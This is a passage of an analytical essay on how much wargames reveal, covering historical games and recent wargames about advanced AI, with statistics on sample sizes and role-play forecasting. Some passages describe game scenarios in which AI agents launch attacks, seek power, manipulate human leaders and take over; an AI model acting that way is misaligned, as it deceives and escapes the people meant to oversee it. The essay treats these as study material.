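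*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* reproduces the rule for these attacks. If the attacker hadn't been hit that year and the target hadn't been hit the year before, the bombs destroyed 50% of the target's capital and 30% of its population. Most other attacks destroyed 30% and 15%, though a heavier category of attack did the same damage in all cases. This rewarded striking first, because a country that waited to be attacked could do only about half as much damage in return. Several attacks in one year counted only as much as the worst of them, which also limited the punishment for striking first.

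The article says the players used the bomb because the game was too abstract to stir their emotions, but the surviving records don't show their reasons. Even a player horrified by nuclear war would have had a reason to strike first if he expected the other side to read the same table.

The social scientists' design, by contrast, favoured restraint. They told the Soviet and European teams to act as they thought the real governments would, and no real government was using nuclear weapons in 1955. Only the American team could try policies that its government might never adopt. Referees could also reject a move that seemed unreasonable given a country's history, and a "Committee on Nature" added events outside any government's control, such as famines and the deaths of leaders. For the fourth and last round, 13 people, including three senior diplomats, spent nearly all their working time on the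 game for a month.

Four games without nuclear war aren't much evidence alone. Even if each had a 50% chance of nuclear war, all four would avoid it one time in 16. Later games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which adopted the format, are more informative. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied 26 of them, played between 1958 and 1972, and found nuclear use in only two, so the restraint wasn't limited to one group at RAND.

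But Pauly's findings don't fit the emotional explanation very well. Players rarely made moral arguments against nuclear weapons, and their reluctance fitted best with deterrence, practicality and concern for reputation. Many did report intense emotional involvement, but there are no comparable answers from the mathematicians' players. RAND's crisis games of the 1960s also had detailed scenarios and free play, but their teams escalated readily, so realism alone evidently doesn't make players cautious. The rules on first strikes, the instructions to the teams and the referees' veto seem at least as likely as the players' feelings to explain the difference.

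### Midway and Millennium Challenge

Nobody accuses RAND's designers of wanting a particular result, but critics say the organisers of two other famous wargames overruled the results because they disliked them.

The first is the Japanese navy's rehearsal for the Battle of Midway in the spring of 1942. In the popular account, an umpire rolled dice and ruled that American land-based bombers had scored nine hits on the Japanese carriers, sinking two. Admiral Ugaki, the fleet's chief of staff, cut the hits to three, so only one carrier sank, and that carrier returned later in the games. A month later, Japan lost four carriers at Midway. The story comes mainly from a postwar book by two Japanese officers, one of whom was the umpire Ugaki had overruled.

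Even if the story is accurate, it doesn't quite support the popular moral. In the real battle, the bombers based on Midway hit none of the Japanese carriers, and aircraft from American carriers sank all four. Ugaki's three hits were therefore a better estimate of what land-based bombers could do than the umpire's nine. A more serious failure was that the planners didn't act on what the game suggested. According to an article for CIMSEC, a maritime security organisation, biases affected Japan's games, and leaders didn't look harder at a critical part of the Midway plan despite the games' insights. The article also credits Japanese games with improving the plan for Pearl Harbor, so the navy could learn from them.

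The second case is Millennium Challenge, which US Joint Forces Command held in the summer of 2002. In the popular version, Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general commanding Red, sank much of the American fleet at the start with missiles and small boats. Control then refloated the ships and restricted what he could do, and Blue won.

Rubel describes the event as a large field exercise with some elements of wargaming, including simulated forces and a Red team. Commentators in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, argue that the command should never have combined a seminar game, an experiment and a live exercise, because the mixture leaves too many variables to analyse any of them. Restoring the sunken fleet was reasonable for the exercise, since real troops had come to train and couldn't do so without it. But citing Blue's later victory as evidence that its new methods worked would be indefensible.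 Van Riper's opening success is better evidence because it came before the fleet was restored, but its value still depends on whether the simulation treated missiles and ship defences realistically.

In *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, a working group of experienced wargamers (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) proposed rules that would have helped in both cases. They wanted Blue to have a real chance of losing. They would also let a game's sponsor play Red, but never play Blue or adjudicate, which would have kept Ugaki from judging his own fleet's plan.

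### Finding the failures in the record

Weuve and colleagues divide a game into ten elements, from its objectives to its audience, and list the ways each can fail. A reader who knows what to look for can find some trace of most of these failures.

| Failure | Likely sign in the record |
|---|---|
| The event was only a discussion | The report gives opinions, but no plans, decisions or losses |
| Organisers fixed the outcome | Umpires reverse Blue's losses, or every choice leads to the same ending |
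| Players lack experience for their roles | Someone playing a president spends the game on a junior officer's problems |
| Umpires allow impossible moves | Results have no rule, calculation or reason beside them |
| Nobody understands the computer model | Players keep disputing the same kind of result, and the staff can't explain it |
| Umpires tell players too little | Players ask why a move failed, get no answer and guess |
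| Organisers skip ahead to save time | The calendar jumps, and the new situation includes decisions that no player made |
| Observers or future readers inhibit players | Teams drop an obvious but embarrassing option without discussing it |
| Analysts claim too much | The report says the game "validated" a plan, without explaining the players' choices |

Some distortions are hard to avoid. For instance, games have to finish on schedule, so organisers almost always skip ahead in time. Rubel says that game reports hardly ever mention the resulting distortion, and he would rather stop a game before it has met all its objectives and continue in a later one.

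In *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2013) identifies two deeper problems, which are worst when a game explores something new with little experience or data to draw on. First, designers treat adjudicators as impartial, although they are the dominant players. Second, designers make the players' decisions the main output. According to Epstein, Downes-Martin's remedy is to study the adjudicators' behaviour as closely as the players', and to value the reasoning behind decisions more than the decisions themselves. Games about advanced AI fit his description because an umpire has almost no data on what such systems could do. Readers of reports on these games can ask who caused each turning point. In the South Flank Exercise, for example, Control kept the crisis going.

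Weuve and colleagues call a game healthy if it meets its objectives. This leaves a gap in their catalogue of failures, because a game that a sponsor commissions to promote a weapon might meet its objectives perfectly. They acknowledge that a healthy game can have harmful side effects, but the 2017 working group takes the problem more seriously. It holds that the opposite of a valid game is one that looks valid and misleads the decision-maker. Three conditions that the group says are found in nearly all scientific fraud are also common in wargaming: the researchers think they already know the answer, their careers are under pressure, and nobody expects to reproduce their results exactly.

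### Games as experiments

Weuve and colleagues doubt that wargames can provide scientific evidence. They compare analyzing a game to writing history. The analyst asks why players made their choices and how other choices might have changed events. This amounts to a counterfactual analysis of an invented crisis, with the advantage that the analyst can question everyone involved.

Other researchers have tried to turn games into experiments. At RAND, Niblack and Kanter designed a crisis game that could be rerun with important variables changed, and a system for recording the play (*Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, 1990).

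The International Crisis Wargame, by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, used this approach on a much larger scale, with 580 players. Teams acted as the leaders of a fictional nuclear power in a crisis with another. The researchers created four versions of the game by varying whether a team had a secret way to launch a cyberattack on the enemy's nuclear command system and whether its own system had a similar weakness.

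Teams that knew their own system was vulnerable didn't rush to use nuclear weapons first, contrary to some theories. Teams with secret access to the enemy's system posed the larger danger because they were more inclined to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. Vulnerability also encouraged some teams to delegate launch authority or automate launches.

How many games does such a study need? Suppose that 30% of teams escalate without AI advice and 60% with it. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding an effect that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance (the study's power) of finding one that does. For these two rates, the standard formula gives the number of games in each arm, meaning each version of the experiment:

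n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(0.30 × 0.70) + (0.60 × 0.40)] / (0.60 − 0.30)² ≈ 39.2

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The study therefore needs about 40 games with the advice and 40 without. Finding a smaller effect takes far more games, such as about 350 in each arm to tell 30% from 40%. Studying rare outcomes also takes many games. If nuclear use occurs in 8% of games, roughly the rate at MIT, a study needs about 255 games in each arm to detect a doubling.

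With ten games in each arm, researchers would have less than a 30% chance of detecting the difference between 30% and 60%. They would usually need to observe a gap of about 45 percentage points for it to be statistically significant, so they would overestimate any effect they did find.

These numbers refer to independent games, not players. A team of five that makes one decision together produces one result. At five to a team, the 580 players in the International Crisis Wargame would make 116 teams, or 29 for each version. That is below 40, but the researchers can use every team to estimate both effects. They can compare all the teams that had a vulnerability with all those that didn't, about 58 on each side, and then regroup the same teams to estimate the effect of the secret way in. With 58 teams on each side, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 55%.

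Few wargames come close to these numbers. RAND's social scientists played their Cold War Game four times and were still testing the design in the first two rounds. The three crisis games that Averch and Lavin described each had a different format and crisis. Even the 26 games at MIT weren't repetitions of a single game. According to another article for CIMSEC, several games under the same rules could indeed show how factors relate to one another, but they are hard to mount, especially large and detailed ones.

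The main reason is the time each game takes. Each of RAND's crisis games took three or four staff between two and four weeks, plus the players' time. At the lowest of those figures, 80 games would take one person more than nine years, though reusing the scenario and maps would save a good deal of that. Researchers who want 80 games therefore tend to make each one short, with a fixed scenario and few moves. They also have to give up much of Control's freedom to improvise. If Control intervened in one run by changing a third country's position, but not in the next, the two runs would differ in more than the factor under study.

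## What have wargames about advanced AI found?

Organisers designed the main programmes of games about advanced AI to teach players, collect ideas or prepare governments for a crisis, not as experiments of this kind. Together the programmes have run at least a hundred games, and reports on them often describe what the games "found". Some of these findings are about what players chose to do, but many others come from the scenario, the rules or the opinions people expressed in discussion.

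### Four teams in a race

Intelligence Rising began in 2017 as an unstructured role-play by researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, who turned it into a tabletop exercise with rules in 2019. It usually has four teams: the American and Chinese governments, an American company such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu. Each turn covers two years. A team picks two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research capacity among projects on a chart of possible AI technologies. Teams commit to their choices before they know the others', and they can keep moves secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, using dice, his own judgement, and each team's scores for military strength, influence, cyber power and money.

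The top technology on the chart is "radically transformative AI", which the designers expect to change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team wins by developing it safely, or by holding a three-point lead over everyone else on one of the four scores for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if someone deploys the technology without enough safety work.

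Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players. The hosts included AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. In at least 25 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

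The facilitators identified 12 groups of recurring patterns. These are some of the main ones:

- Companies raced each other, recruited each other's researchers, and told governments how important safety was while putting off their own safety work.
- Teams stole AI models or research secrets from one another in most games.
- Companies sided with their own country's government, though American companies deceived theirs much more often than Chinese ones did.
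- When one side was about to deploy transformative AI, the other side sometimes attacked to stop it.
- In about a third of the most recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories, which slowed American AI but didn't stop it.
- In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, at least one party usually cheated.

The most striking result is that no team that was ready to deploy transformative AI ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns. The facilitators offered this choice explicitly in almost every game, and many of the players knew the safety arguments well. It is also the result least likely to suffer from faulty memory, because a facilitator would probably remember an exception. Suppose that 40 teams faced the choice independently and each had a probability p of delaying. The largest p that would still produce no delays 5% of the time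 is given by

(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.07

This would mean that players like these delay less than about 7% of the time under these rules. But the rules give them a strong reason not to delay. Teams often reached transformative AI on the last turn, when a team that waits gives up its chance of winning and can't benefit later. A real company that postpones a launch still exists the following year. Some teams did agree to pause development earlier in the game, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say this often prevented a catastrophe, though they think such a pause may be less realistic. The timing of the choice may therefore have mattered more than how much the players cared about safety.

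### The facilitators as the source

All of these patterns come from three people, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who helped design the game, ran it and co-wrote the paper. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who hadn't run any of the games, used a fixed procedure, called structured elicitation, to draw out what they knew. He gave each of the three the notes from the games that person had run. Each wrote a list of answers to three questions, and they then sorted all the answers into groups together.

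Writing separately first keeps one person from dominating, but it doesn't correct errors all three share. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators' views weren't independent, because the facilitators had been exchanging lessons for years. They had also filled in the form for recording a game after only 17 of the 43 games. The paper therefore mostly describes frequency with phrases such as "often" or "in quite a few games", and a reader can't tell whether "often" means 15 games or 35. A game that ended in a missile strike is also easier to remember than one in which the teams negotiated quietly.

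A further difficulty is that the facilitators decided what the players' moves led to, so they were partly reporting their own rulings and rules.

| Reported pattern | What the design contributed |
|---|---|
| Governments react too late | Companies' advances keep creating new problems unless governments act early |
| Elections disrupt American policy | The American team faces an election every second turn |
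| China can nationalise companies more easily | American attempts have to pass extra checks, which stand for Congress or the courts |
| Parties to an agreement cheat | The facilitator can ask each party in secret whether it will comply or defect |

These assumptions are reasonable, and Congress probably would resist the nationalisation of Microsoft, but a game that assumes this can't also be evidence for it. The evidence comes from how the players responded. For example, American teams sometimes used their few policy actions to try to win the next election, though the rules didn't force them to.

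The findings about China need particular care. Teams playing China tended to take safety seriously and to be more consistent than teams playing the United States. However, most players were American or European, and many were less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones. In one game, one experienced player played the entire Chinese government. The games are therefore evidence of what Westerners interested in AI risk think a sensible Chinese government would do. The facilitators say that running the games made them more willing to accept China "winning" the race if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries, but they based this conclusion partly on Western portrayals of China. Beliefs they formed in one game could also have affected their rulings in the next.

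Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) goes too far in reporting that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. The designers built a game about a race, and one of its two stated purposes was to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. They also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would take rapid progress seriously, and were dismayed when the faster pace proved more accurate. The games support the conditional claim that informed people who face the games' incentives will usually race, even when they know the dangers. Whether real companies face the same incentives is a separate question. The game also left out the start-ups that developed many of the leading systems, except as outside shocks, so it provides little evidence about a race with many competitors.

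### Advising the president for two hours

RAND's Infinite Potential exercises have no competing teams. *Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, a report in the series by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), describes the format, which RAND calls "Day After". Usually, 10 to 16 people play members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on national security. The facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the players need no preparation.

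An expert briefs the players on the crisis. The players ask questions, discuss the options their imaginary staffs have prepared, and agree on or argue over what to recommend to the president. The scenario then jumps ahead in time and usually gets worse, and the players repeat these steps. At the end they review their earlier advice, and in some sessions they discuss what could have prevented the crisis. The exercise takes two hours.

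In the Robot Insurgency scenario, an unknown attacker uses a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure to kill 26 people in Los Angeles. The players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI system, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. Because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while cooperating closely with it, the players asked for better ways to trace such attacks and looked for measures that would help in every case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. In the second turn, they learned that AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world and taking over factories.

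The format is good at identifying the fact on which a decision depends, and it gives officials a reason to find ways of establishing that fact before a crisis. It provides much weaker evidence of what a government would do, because the players only give advice, no opponent reacts to it, and the designers have already written the second turn, so the advice can't change what happens next. These exercises barely count as wargames if the term requires players to face the consequences of their decisions. RAND's Rich Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness", which is realistic for a two-hour discussion.

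Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of players' time. That works out at 13 or 14 people per run. The mix of players varied a great deal. The four runs of Robot Insurgency had 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials and 33 of them analysts from RAND or elsewhere. One run had 11 officials and no analysts, while another had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. Smith and colleagues concentrate on themes that came up across all four runs. Comparing those two runs might have given a first hint of whether officials and analysts advise differently, although the scenario changed slightly between runs.

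### What players recommended and what they did

RAND has published similar reports on other scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers a race for AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers an AI-designed virus. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers a Chinese campaign to exploit unrest in the United States.

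| Scenario | Runs | The crisis | What the players had to judge | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI in a year, then an American company claims to have reached it and asks for government support | Whether the technical claims are true, and whether being first brings a lasting advantage | Government experts who can check such claims, and a framework for working with AI companies |
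| Viral Uplift | 10 | The virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, and others race to acquire similar weapons | Whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on dangerous groups | Above all, better biological surveillance and early warning |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | China spreads propaganda about AI safety and lost jobs, then attacks AI infrastructure | Who is behind a mixture of protest, propaganda and sabotage | Faster attribution, and better coordination with states and allies |

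Two Moonshots, by Predd and colleagues, has the most informative result because it connects the players' advice to their beliefs. Players who worried mainly about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players who expected whoever came first to gain a lasting advantage also wanted to act faster, even if this meant bypassing normal government procedures.

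People with relevant experience were given identical briefings and still disagreed about how much it would matter if China reached AGI first. The briefings couldn't answer that question. The president could learn from better intelligence how close China was to AGI, but that wouldn't resolve the disagreement either. This finding is more useful than the fact that players who feared China recommended competing with it, which was predictable without a game.

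The Societal Warfare report shows how easily a scenario's premise can be reported as a finding. According to RAND, the players found that hostile propaganda worked because its targets already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because it was convincing. But the players couldn't have found this out, because the American public didn't take part in the game. The designers had written a scenario in which China exploited existing grievances, and the players gave their opinion of why that would work. RAND then added its own recommendations, including retraining for workers and education about AI. Both the opinion and the recommendations may well be right, but neither is an observation of how propaganda works.

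The reports contain some observations of how players behaved, as well as what they recommended. In Societal Warfare, the players struggled to decide who was responsible quickly enough to respond. This may reflect the game's format as much as how governments behave. A real committee would have its own staff and could meet again the next morning with new intelligence, though its members would also have far more to lose by blaming the wrong country.

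The lists of what players wanted also partly reflect how RAND collects its data. In every session, a notetaker records the issues that mattered, the capabilities players wished they had, and the "playbooks" (plans prepared in advance) they thought necessary. A report based on these notes will almost inevitably conclude that the government needs more capabilities and more plans. Players also don't have to pay for what they request. A team with a fixed budget would have to choose between biological surveillance and secure communications, and that choice would be better evidence of what its members thought most important.

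### Two syntheses, some of the same games

RAND has also combined results in two larger reports, each based on 26 games. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers April 2025 to May 2026 and uses the scenarios "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society". The other report covers June 2025 to February 2026 and uses five scenarios: "Business and Civil Society", "Cyber Surprise", "Remote Control", and two about energy, one set in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula. This second report deals more with the loss of technical control over AI.

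Business and Civil Society is in both lists, and the two periods overlap by about nine months, so some games probably count towards both totals. RAND's summaries don't give the number of games for each scenario, but if RAND played each of the other four scenarios in the second report at least once, at most 22 of that report's games used Business and Civil Society. In that case, the two reports together draw on between 30 and 52 different games. (Girven's 52 runs are a separate count, from before many of these games took place.) A warning that appears in both reports may come partly from the same people in the same session.

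In nearly every game in the economic report, players warned that AGI could eliminate whole categories of jobs faster than retraining schemes or unemployment benefits could respond. They also expected income tax revenue to shrink just as more people needed help. Many worried that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist governments. They found no good way to choose between adopting AI quickly to keep up with China, which could worsen unrest at home, and going slowly, which could mean losing economic and political ground. One of their ideas was for Congress to authorise in advance emergency spending that would start automatically when job losses passed a set level.

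The exercise started from a crisis of mass unemployment, so the agreement among these groups is not a forecast of one. They agreed about how well existing institutions would cope with such a crisis. Their views on that question deserve some weight, since the players included former officials and business leaders who knew those institutions.

RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes for this report, and researchers then checked its output for accuracy and completeness. Combining notes from 26 discussions favours views that many people expressed. But one former treasury official who thought the tax system would cope might be more worth hearing than a dozen players who repeated the common view. In its crisis games of the 1960s, RAND had observers write down the losing minority arguments, and it would be useful to know whether the new summaries include any arguments of this kind.

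### An open-weight rival in the second turn

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, took the Day After format to Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of their country's cabinet. The results are in Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

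In the first turn, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the company behind it. Ministers could therefore pressure the company, but doing so meant admitting their own failure and damaging a national champion. They also had no independent way to test the model, so they relied on what the company chose to tell them.

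In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model, with few safeguards, for anyone to download. The government lost its leverage because criminals could switch to the new model if officials restricted FlowGPT, and nobody could easily monitor the copies or add safeguards to them. The officials had to discuss how to prevent the misuse of a model they couldn't control. Other proposals, such as protecting critical infrastructure and working with allies, didn't depend on any one company's cooperation.

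The rival model has the same effect as a redirecting counterfactual. A government that restricts one model changes little if another can soon do the same job. The exercise can't show how likely that is, because the designers decided that a rival would appear and be just as good. If the rival had been a year behind, restricting FlowGPT might have given the government valuable time.

The same officials faced the crisis first without the open-weight model and then with it. The change between turns could therefore have come from the model, from the time they had already spent on the problem, or from the worsening crisis. To separate these effects, Shamir and colleagues would need some groups to face the open-weight model from the start, and more sessions than the three they ran in three countries.

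The officials had no agreed threshold for when a wave of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were dealing with when they could have been responding. They asked for thresholds to be agreed in advance, and this delay is stronger evidence of the need for them than the request alone.

RAND's Tsunami is a game about relations between countries. Its players deal with the decisions of national leaders who are developing AGI and introducing it into their societies while facing economic, military and cultural problems. Unlike the Day After format, a game of this kind can address how one government's decision to deploy AGI changes what others do. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (RAND, 2025) sets out lessons about how nations might behave and how to design games on the subject. The paper's summary does not give the number of games or their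 outcomes, so it cannot be used to estimate how often any kind of behaviour occurred.

### Who leads the pause?

The AI Futures Project, the research group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, runs wargames in which one player controls the AI systems and others play governments, leading AI companies and the AI safety community. The player controlling the AIs draws their goals from a set that includes goals the developers intended, goals they didn't intend, and mixtures of the two. In one recent game, the scenario began about nine months before the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

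A participant in two of these exercises has published an account of both. In one game, the American government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and it considered both an AI takeover and American dominance unacceptable, but the AIs won easily.

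The player attributes the difference to bargaining power. If negotiations fail, the United States can keep racing with more computing power than anyone else, and will probably win if the AIs don't take over. China knows this, so it will accept almost any American proposal that guarantees it a share of the benefits. In the American-led game, China made a counterproposal but couldn't persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support it, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. When China leads, it has no comparable threat, and even if it is ahead in safety research, it may have nothing to offer an American government that isn't worried.

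This is a plausible argument, and it would be plausible without the games. The games add little support, because they differed in more than which government was worried. Other differences could explain the result just as well:

- The AIs in the Chinese-led game sought power within certain ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which these AIs would have avoided anyway. Different goals might have been easier to detect, or harmless.
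- The AIs were extremely persuasive. They advised everyone of importance and used conflicts between humans for their own ends, which a game with less conflict would have made harder.
- Missile strikes destroyed many of the world's data centres, and with them much of its computing power.
- Others involved in the game thought that China had played too cautiously and should have pushed for a deal earlier. With only nine months to act, a slow start could have decided the outcome.

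Chance could also explain this difference. If humans win half of all such games whichever government leads, then a pair of games, one led by each government, will produce a win under the United States and a loss under China one time in four. Even if humans won every American-led game and lost every Chinese-led one, there would need to be three games of each kind before the probability of a complete split by chance, in either direction, fell below 5%.

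The scenario also determined much of the outcome of the American-led game, because it assumed that the strongest country wanted a pause and was good at getting one. The human victory suggests that the other players will go along with such a government, but it isn't evidence of how likely such a government is.

One game of each kind therefore gives a testable hypothesis. The organisers could fix the AIs' goals, play several games with each government in the lead, and vary how much computing power China has. If bargaining power is the explanation, humans should do better under Chinese leadership when China has more computing power. If they lose just as often, the cause is probably something else, such as the AIs' skill at persuasion.

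### What kind of claim can each programme support?

Several of these programmes report the same things, including pressure to race, distrust between Washington and Beijing, and governments that depend on AI companies for information. This agreement is weaker evidence because the programmes are not fully independent. They all assume that AI is, or soon will be, powerful enough to cause a crisis, and most of them recruit heavily among people who work on AI policy.

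| Programme | Games | Comparison group | Kind of claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | None | Informed players with these incentives usually race; rough impressions of which strategies recur |
| Infinite Potential, reports on one scenario | 4, 6, 7 and 10 | None | Which unanswered questions divide advisers, and what they would want in a crisis |
| Infinite Potential, two syntheses | 26 each, or 30 to 52 different games in all | None | Which concerns come up in many sessions, but not how likely the crises are |
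| Tsunami | No count in RAND's summary | None described | Ideas about how states might react to one another's AGI |
| European exercises | 3 | The same officials before and after the rival model appeared, always in that order | Which gaps in preparation slow officials down, and which measures depend on a cooperative company |
| AI Futures exercises | 2 in the published account | One game against one, with several differences | A hypothesis about who has the bargaining power to lead a pause |

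## Do wargames show what real decision-makers do?

Most of the crises portrayed in games about advanced AI have never happened, so researchers can't compare the games with real events. They can, however, have people act out a past dispute and compare the players' decision with the real one, as long as the players don't recognise the case.

### Role-players, game theorists and guesswork

The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong have come closest to a controlled test of this kind. Green's *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002) added new experiments to a series that Armstrong had begun in the 1970s. They wrote descriptions of real disputes, disguised most of the names, and listed three to six decisions that might have ended each dispute.

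In the role-plays, each student received one part, such as a union negotiator or the mediator in a nurses' pay dispute. The students read the description, met in their groups and bargained in character, usually for half an hour to an hour. Each group's decision counted as one forecast. Other students read the same material and chose the decision they thought most likely. Green also emailed 558 game theorists, and 21 sent forecasts.

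In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) added three disputes of kinds that game theorists had tried to predict. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts in the combined data.

| Dispute | Chance | Students' judgement (354 forecasts) | Game theorists (101) | Student role-players (105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
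| American football players want a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| One telephone company tries to buy another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| A steel company's managers consider new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee contests her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria quarrel over the Euphrates in 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
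| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-players were right twice as often as anyone else, and they beat the game theorists in all eight disputes. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of the role-players winning every dispute would be (1/2)⁸, or about 0.004. The role-playing groups' most common decision was right in seven disputes, compared with three for the game theorists. Green and Armstrong had asked 77 academics, students and practitioners to guess the results, and the median guess was higher for the game theorists (50%) than for the role-players (40%).

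Individual rows of the table are less reliable. In the telephone takeover, for example, four of ten groups were right, which would happen by chance more than a fifth of the time.

Critics of the first study suggested that game theory might suit other kinds of conflict better, so Green added the three new disputes. The game theorists' accuracy rose to 39% on those three, but the role-players' was 63%. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, argued that the design had, if anything, favoured the game theorists, but he was not a neutral judge, since he was a pioneer of the role-playing method.

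Two other objections are stronger. Green found no evidence that the game theorists had built formal models, so he tested the judgement of people who know game theory, not the theory itself. He also dropped a dispute from the original study, about a drug company and its customers, in which the game theorists had beaten the role-players by 84% to 76%. His reason was sensible, because the role-play left out the customers and so the role-players had no opponent to interact with. But he dropped the dispute after seeing the results, and doing so lowered the game theorists' average in that study from 37% to 28%.

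The 62% figure also makes the method look more accurate than it would be in practice. For six of the eight disputes, the researchers listed the possible decisions after the dispute had ended. Everyone chose from the same list, so the comparison between methods is fair, but a government facing a live crisis has no list that is sure to include the right answer.

Acting out the dispute seems to help people predict decisions more than thinking about the other side does. In *Role Thinking* (2011), Green and Armstrong asked people to consider how each party would see the situation and then predict its decision. Students were right 33% of the time and naval postgraduates 31%, hardly better than chance.

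These studies are the best evidence that a game can show what real decision-makers will do, and they count against the common claim that games can't predict anything. But they cover a narrow case. The players made one decision in a dispute that had really happened, with the real parties' positions in front of them, and nobody adjudicated the results. In the AI games, players start from an invented situation, someone adjudicates the results of their moves, and they go on to a second and third crisis built on the first.

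### The Vietnam games

An accurate game is of little use to people who don't believe it. Green describes how executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, played the managers of rival generators before a new market opened. They behaved so differently in the game from how they expected the real market to behave that they ignored the result. According to one of the company's managers, the game turned out to be right, and ignoring it was a costly mistake.

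The most famous case is Sigma, a series of political-military games that the Pentagon ran from 1962 to 1967. Schneider and Ganz (2024) write in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* that the games repeatedly pointed to a long and costly war that bombing would not win, even though the scenarios, rules and players changed.

Sigma I-64 took place in April 1964, when American officials were considering whether to bomb North Vietnam. It had three teams of about 15 players and free adjudication, according to the archive entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report* (1964). Blue bombed the North, and Red responded by sending more troops to the South. The game ended without a decision, according to Ford's *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*, a CIA officer's account of the period. Blue could expand the war and risk bringing in China, or back down and lose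 prestige. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, angrily claimed that the game was rigged. Sustained American bombing of the North began less than a year later.

In the 1964 U.S. war game on Vietnam, the prediction that Hanoi would withstand the bombing came from the American officials who played Red and from Control, not from a decision by players standing in for American leaders. This is the part of the forecast that people admire, and a press article in the CIA's files has the headline *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*. In the Hoover Institution interview *Games People Play* (2024), Schneider says that many officials dismissed the results because Control was guessing about things nobody could model, such as how much punishment the North could take. She adds that a game's results can turn out to be right even if there wasn't good reason to believe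 them.

Officials reached the same conclusion without a game. According to Ford, a small group of intelligence officers under Robert Johnson of the State Department reported in March 1964 that Hanoi would not give up if bombed and would respond to escalation by escalating too. A few weeks later, CIA officers from the office that had contributed to the report took part in Sigma I-64, so the game may have repeated what well-informed people already thought.

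Blue's behaviour is the better test of whether players act like real leaders, and Ford says that the later air campaign somewhat resembled Blue's. The resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems, because Blue included firm believers in air power and the president had already ordered planning for strikes on the North. The Hoover Institution says that the games correctly predicted when the bombing would start and when Marines would land at Da Nang. That claim calls for the same caution, because the dates in a game usually come from the scenario or from Control, and the staff may well have known about the government's plans.

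The accounts also differ on some basic facts. Schneider and Ganz emphasise the seniority of the players, but Ford says the players in Sigma I-64 were lieutenant colonels to brigadier generals, and more senior people reviewed the game at the end. Schneider and Ganz also credit the games with recognising the importance of public opinion, but two CIA officers who played in April 1964 complained at the time that the game had seriously underestimated it.

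### Hits without misses

Even if Sigma was right about everything, a list of successful games can't establish how far to trust the next one. That depends on how often games give the same warning before policies that succeed. By Bayes' rule,

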